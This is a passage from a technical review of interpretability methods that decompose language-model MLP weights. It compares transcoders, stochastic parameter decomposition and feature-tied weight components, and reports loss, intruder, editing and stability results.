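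Other communities determine whether "is" or "are" follows "there", copy a file name from earlier in the text, or add numbers. Many of them also have fewer than ten neurons. Most prompts remain unexplained, however. With communities of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. They suggest that the remaining prompts may involve computations that no small group of neurons carries out, or groups that their method failed to find.

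## Learned weight components as the unit of analysis

When a computation is spread over many neurons, neurons may be the wrong units for dividing up the weights. The effective matrix of a gated layer is a sum of rank-one pieces with one switch each, and training fixes both the pieces and the rule for switching them. Several methods keep this form but learn new pieces and switches from the trained model. Transcoders replace a whole MLP layer with a sparser one, while parameter decomposition splits up the model's own weight matrices.

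### Transcoders

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) train a wide ReLU network to imitate one MLP layer. It receives the MLP's input x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines when it is active. Its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is multiplied by the activation and added to the output. Training minimizes the squared difference between TC(x) and the MLP's output, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. The penalty keeps most features at exactly zero on any one input.

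This design makes circuits easy to compute. Suppose a feature has activation z and decoder vector d, and a feature in a later layer has encoder vector e. The first feature's direct contribution to the second is

z × (d·e)

The dot product d·e depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text, and only the activation z depends on the input. If d·e is 0.5, an activation of 4 contributes 2. A gradient taken through the original MLP doesn't split this way, because all of it changes with the input. The fixed part can also be informative by itself. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "kowski", "chenko" and other endings of European surnames, most of them Polish.

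A transcoder needs only one fixed dot product per connection, while a gated neuron needs two, one for its gate edge and one for its up edge.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested transcoders on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, all with ungated MLPs. With the same number of active features, the transcoders raised the model's loss about as much as sparse autoencoders did, or less. In a blind rating of 50 random features of each kind, 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features had a recognizable meaning.

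Transcoders are now commonly used, including on models with gated MLPs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses a published set with 163,840 features for Qwen3 models. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs of an image generator with transcoders at once and gets qualitatively the same images, though not identical ones. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds an error node to each circuit to account for the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder misses, but what that node represents is unexplained.

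A transcoder of a SwiGLU layer contains no gate or up vectors, so its active features need not correspond to anything the gates select. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a transcoder can look clear and predict well while relying on shortcuts or memorization. Shabalin and Piotrowski matched many late-layer transcoder features to single neurons, which suggests that transcoders follow the original layer at least in part.

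### Splitting a weight matrix

Parameter decomposition avoids the replacement network. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components,

W ≈ Σᵢ dᵢvᵢᵀ

where component i reads the direction vᵢ and writes the direction dᵢ. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so countless decompositions would give the same sum. To choose among them, the method looks for components of which as few as possible are needed on any one input. A causal importance function gives each component a value γᵢ(x) between 0 and 1. At 0, we should be able to remove the component, fully or partly, without changing the model's output. At 1, the component has to stay at full strength.

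In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) learn the components and their importance functions together. A training step works as follows:

1. Run the original model on an input and record the vector that enters each weight matrix.
2. Take the dot product of that vector with each component's read direction. A tiny MLP, one per component, turns this single number into an importance.
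3. Draw a random mask for each component, between its importance and 1. An importance of 0.2 allows any mask from 0.2 to 1, and an importance of 1 allows only 1.
4. Multiply each component by its mask, add the components up, and run the model with the resulting matrices.
5. Add up the loss. One term measures how far the output has moved from the original, another how far the unmasked components are from summing to the original weights, and a third is a penalty on the importances, Σᵢ |γᵢ|ᵖ.
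6. Adjust the components and the importance functions to lower the loss.

A variant of step 4 masks one matrix at a time, because masking every matrix together makes the training signal noisy. The importance functions could reproduce the model perfectly by outputting 1 for everything, but the penalty lets a component keep a high importance only where removing it would make the reproduction worse.

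Applying random masks is a stricter test than removing all the unneeded components at once. Suppose one component adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that tests only this case could classify both as unneeded. Random masks often weaken one more than the other, which changes the output, so both must get a high importance.

The 2025 paper tests the method on toy models whose mechanisms are known. One model compresses five inputs into two dimensions. Given 20 components, the method used only five, and their directions matched the true ones almost perfectly. Another model uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, one per input. The method split its first matrix into 100 components, one for each function and each connected to many neurons. Single neurons could not have been the right unit in that model because it was built to have more functions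 than neurons. Linsefors's argument against superposition in MLP neurons, however, implies that language models may seldom be like this.

When the penalty was too small, several components had high importance for the same input, and when it was too large, importances fell well below 1 and the output got worse.

### A component beside a gated neuron

A component has three parts that line up with those of a gated neuron:

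| | Gated neuron | Weight component |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Up vector | Read direction |
| Switch | Gate value | Causal importance |
| Writes | Down vector | Write direction |
| Location | Across three matrices | Inside one matrix |

If we use the importances as masks, the matrix becomes Σᵢ γᵢ(x) dᵢvᵢᵀ. This is the formula for the effective matrix of a gated layer, with γᵢ(x) in place of the gate value.

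Unlike a gate value, an importance is not part of what the model computes. In the original model, every component acts at full strength on every input. An importance of 0 means that removing the component would have done no harm, either because the input has nothing along the read direction or because the component's contribution is lost further on, for instance when it reaches only neurons whose gates are closed. Importances for the components of a SwiGLU layer's up projection would therefore partly reflect the built-in gates.

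The two kinds of switch also differ in how much information they can use. A built-in gate depends on one dot product with the vector at its own position. The importance functions in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* can use even less, because the dot product that sets the switch is also the value being switched, as in a ReLU neuron.

The next version of the method, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), instead computes all the importances with a single eight-layer transformer. Its input is the vectors entering every decomposed matrix, from the first layer to the last, at every position in the text. Based on its published dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the 67-million-parameter model being decomposed. It can also use later words, which that model cannot. Some of this access is justified, because attention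 may carry what a component writes to a later position, so later words can affect whether the component is needed.

### A small language model in 10,000 components

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with plain GELU MLPs. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 components, about 10,000 of which remained in use after training. On average, 205 components had an importance above zero at each position.

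The 2026 version also trains with adversarial masks in addition to random ones. An optimizer adjusts the adversarial masks to make the output as wrong as possible within the allowed range. Another new term penalizes components that are needed often. One component needed half the time receives a slightly larger penalty than the combined penalty for two components that are each needed a quarter of the time. This favors separating unrelated functions that happen to fit in the same rank-one matrix.

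The table shows the model's loss under different masks. The last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it first reached that loss.

| Masks | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
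| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the components marked as needed raises the loss by about 8.5%, roughly three times the 2.9% limit that inneratom-ai used when counting neurons. The 8.5% figure includes the effect of pruning attention, which inneratom-ai left intact. The 2026 papers on weight components compare them mainly with transcoders, and neither paper directly compares them with neuron circuits like those of Arora and colleagues.

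When each method was trained in its usual way, components raised the loss less than transcoders did at equal sparsity, and this held for three ways of counting active units. Part of the advantage came from the training target, because components are trained to preserve the model's final output, while transcoders are usually trained to match one layer at a time. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, the best transcoders did better than the components.

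Those transcoders, however, did badly on inputs unlike the ones they were trained on. When we replace all four MLPs, each transcoder can read either the original model's vectors or the vectors that the earlier replacements have altered. Transcoders trained on original vectors raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on original vectors, but by 2.9 to 3.5 on altered ones. Those trained on altered vectors also did badly on original ones. The components raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under every condition. A good imitation of each MLP should work in both settings, so the transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors.

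Transcoders also tend to split a general feature into several narrow ones when given a larger dictionary. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available weight components eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This count uses a stricter definition of "in use" than the figure of 10,000.) The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary.

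### Components tied to activation features

A 540-million-parameter importance function for a 67-million-parameter model would be hard to scale up. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use a much simpler rule to decide which weight components are on. They train a sparse encoder on the residual stream, as in a sparse autoencoder, and pair each of its features with one weight component, which is on exactly when that feature is active. They train the features to reconstruct the residual stream and the active components to reconstruct the weight matrix's output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through the rest of the model.

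For a component with read direction v and write direction d, whose feature has encoder vector w, the contribution is essentially

step(w·r) (v·x) d

where r is the residual stream and x is the input to the matrix. Apart from competition between features for a limited number of places, this is the step-gated neuron of Fiat and colleagues. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is the special case in which w and v are the same vector.

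They decomposed one matrix in each of three models into 24,576 or 36,864 components, with an average of 32 active per token, and compared the result with a transcoder adapted to the same matrix and with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. In the intruder test, a language model is given four examples that activate one component and one that activates a different component, and must find the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20. In the editing test, they pick a feature of a separately trained sparse autoencoder and delete from the weights the components that seem to affect it most. The score is how much that feature changes relative to the others, divided by the result of deleting random components.

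| Matrix | Test | Cao and colleagues | Transcoder | Bushnaq and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input | Intruder | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| | Editing | 3.1× | 3.0× | 0.9× |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | Intruder | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| | Editing | 2.7× | 4.3× | 0.5× |
| Qwen3 8B, attention output | Intruder | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| | Editing | 6.7× | 2.5× | 0.9× |

The transcoder has the better editing score on Gemma and a similar intruder score on Qwen. The poor results in the last column may be partly due to tuning. Cao and colleagues used the same penalty on importances for all three models, while Bushnaq and colleagues say that this penalty often has to be tuned. Cao and colleagues also tried adjusting the penalty automatically, and report that this did not change their conclusions.

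The editing ratios make the edits look better than they were, because random deletions did much worse. Even in the Qwen matrix, the change in the chosen feature was only about 5% as large as the change in the others.

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into a total of 442,368 components. In the MLP of layer 7, one component of the first matrix is active on names such as NBC and Fox. The component of the second matrix that it interacts with most strongly is active in news-related text generally. Cao and colleagues interpret the pair as a step from particular news organizations to the broader topic.

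The Gemma matrix is the only one in the two 2026 papers that belongs to a gated MLP. It is the down projection, which receives its input after the gates have acted. Nobody has yet used these methods to divide up a gate projection and compare the learned switches with the MLP's built-in gates.

### Do the learned switches describe the model?

An importance function trained to reproduce a model's output could succeed without finding anything in the model. In an extreme example from Bushnaq and colleagues, each text in the training data has its own made-up component, which produces the right output on that text and is marked as needed only there. These components would reproduce the output perfectly with only one active per text, but they would be a lookup table.

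A subtler failure is that the pattern of switches can encode the answer, as the gates did in the constant-input experiment of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. Similarly, an importance function that reads every layer of a language model could compute the prediction and then select components that produce it.

Random and adversarial masks guard against both failures because they switch unneeded components back on in arbitrary combinations. The entries of a lookup table would then interfere with one another, and any information encoded in the pattern of zeros would be corrupted.

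In the text "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of components that preserves this prediction, once with adversarial masks and once without.

| Search | Components kept | Probability of "her", all others removed | Probability of "her", adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial masks | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
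| With adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six components suggest a simple explanation, in which one path carries the femaleness of "princess" forward and the other responds to the verb and predicts a pronoun. But the model is more confident with only these six components than it was with all its weights, which should not happen. The search had also removed the parts that raised the probability of other words, and an adversary could restore them. The larger set is much more robust, although it too makes the model overconfident when everything else is removed.

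This result is relevant to neuron circuits because Arora and colleagues compute each faithfulness and completeness score from a single combination of replaced neurons, which is not chosen adversarially. Some of the neurons left out of a 200-neuron circuit could matter in untested combinations.

The components found by Bushnaq and colleagues also fail some adversarial tests. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimizing the masks, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. So removing certain combinations of supposedly unneeded components ruins the model's output.

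Requiring complete robustness may be too strict. If 50 idle components each add 0.1 to some number and another 50 each subtract 0.1, together they contribute nothing, but an adversary who removes only the second 50 raises the number by 5. The evaluation makes such attacks harder by applying the same adversarial choices to a whole batch of texts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone might want to make, but they have no firm answer on how much robustness is enough.

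Cao and colleagues' components have had less testing of this kind. They train the components without random masks and without requiring them to sum to the original matrix, because adding these terms gave mixed or worse results. The reconstruction is therefore weak evidence about whether inactive components are safe to remove. The editing test is better evidence because it changes the real weights. So is an experiment on GPT-2 small in which deleting one pair of components from an attention head largely suppressed the attention pattern they were supposed to produce.

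Bushnaq and colleagues also edited weights, changing the write direction of a component that responds to the first character of emoticons so that it favored the letter "o". This turned the model's emoticons into surprised faces. A conventional fine-tuning method trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects than the edit. Fine-tuning on only ten examples had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers say they picked this case because the model seemed to have components used only for emoticons. The edit shows that at least some components can be changed as separate parts of the model.

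Repeating the decomposition from different random starting points gives less stable results. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each component with its nearest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for read directions and 0.48 for write directions, but only 0.28 for whole components. Untrained components scored about 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01. Ordinary transcoders were more consistent, reaching 0.81 on their decoder or encoder directions, despite their fragility in the replacement test. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, two researchers could mark different components as needed for the same prediction and both be right, whereas a gate's value on a given input is fixed by the model.
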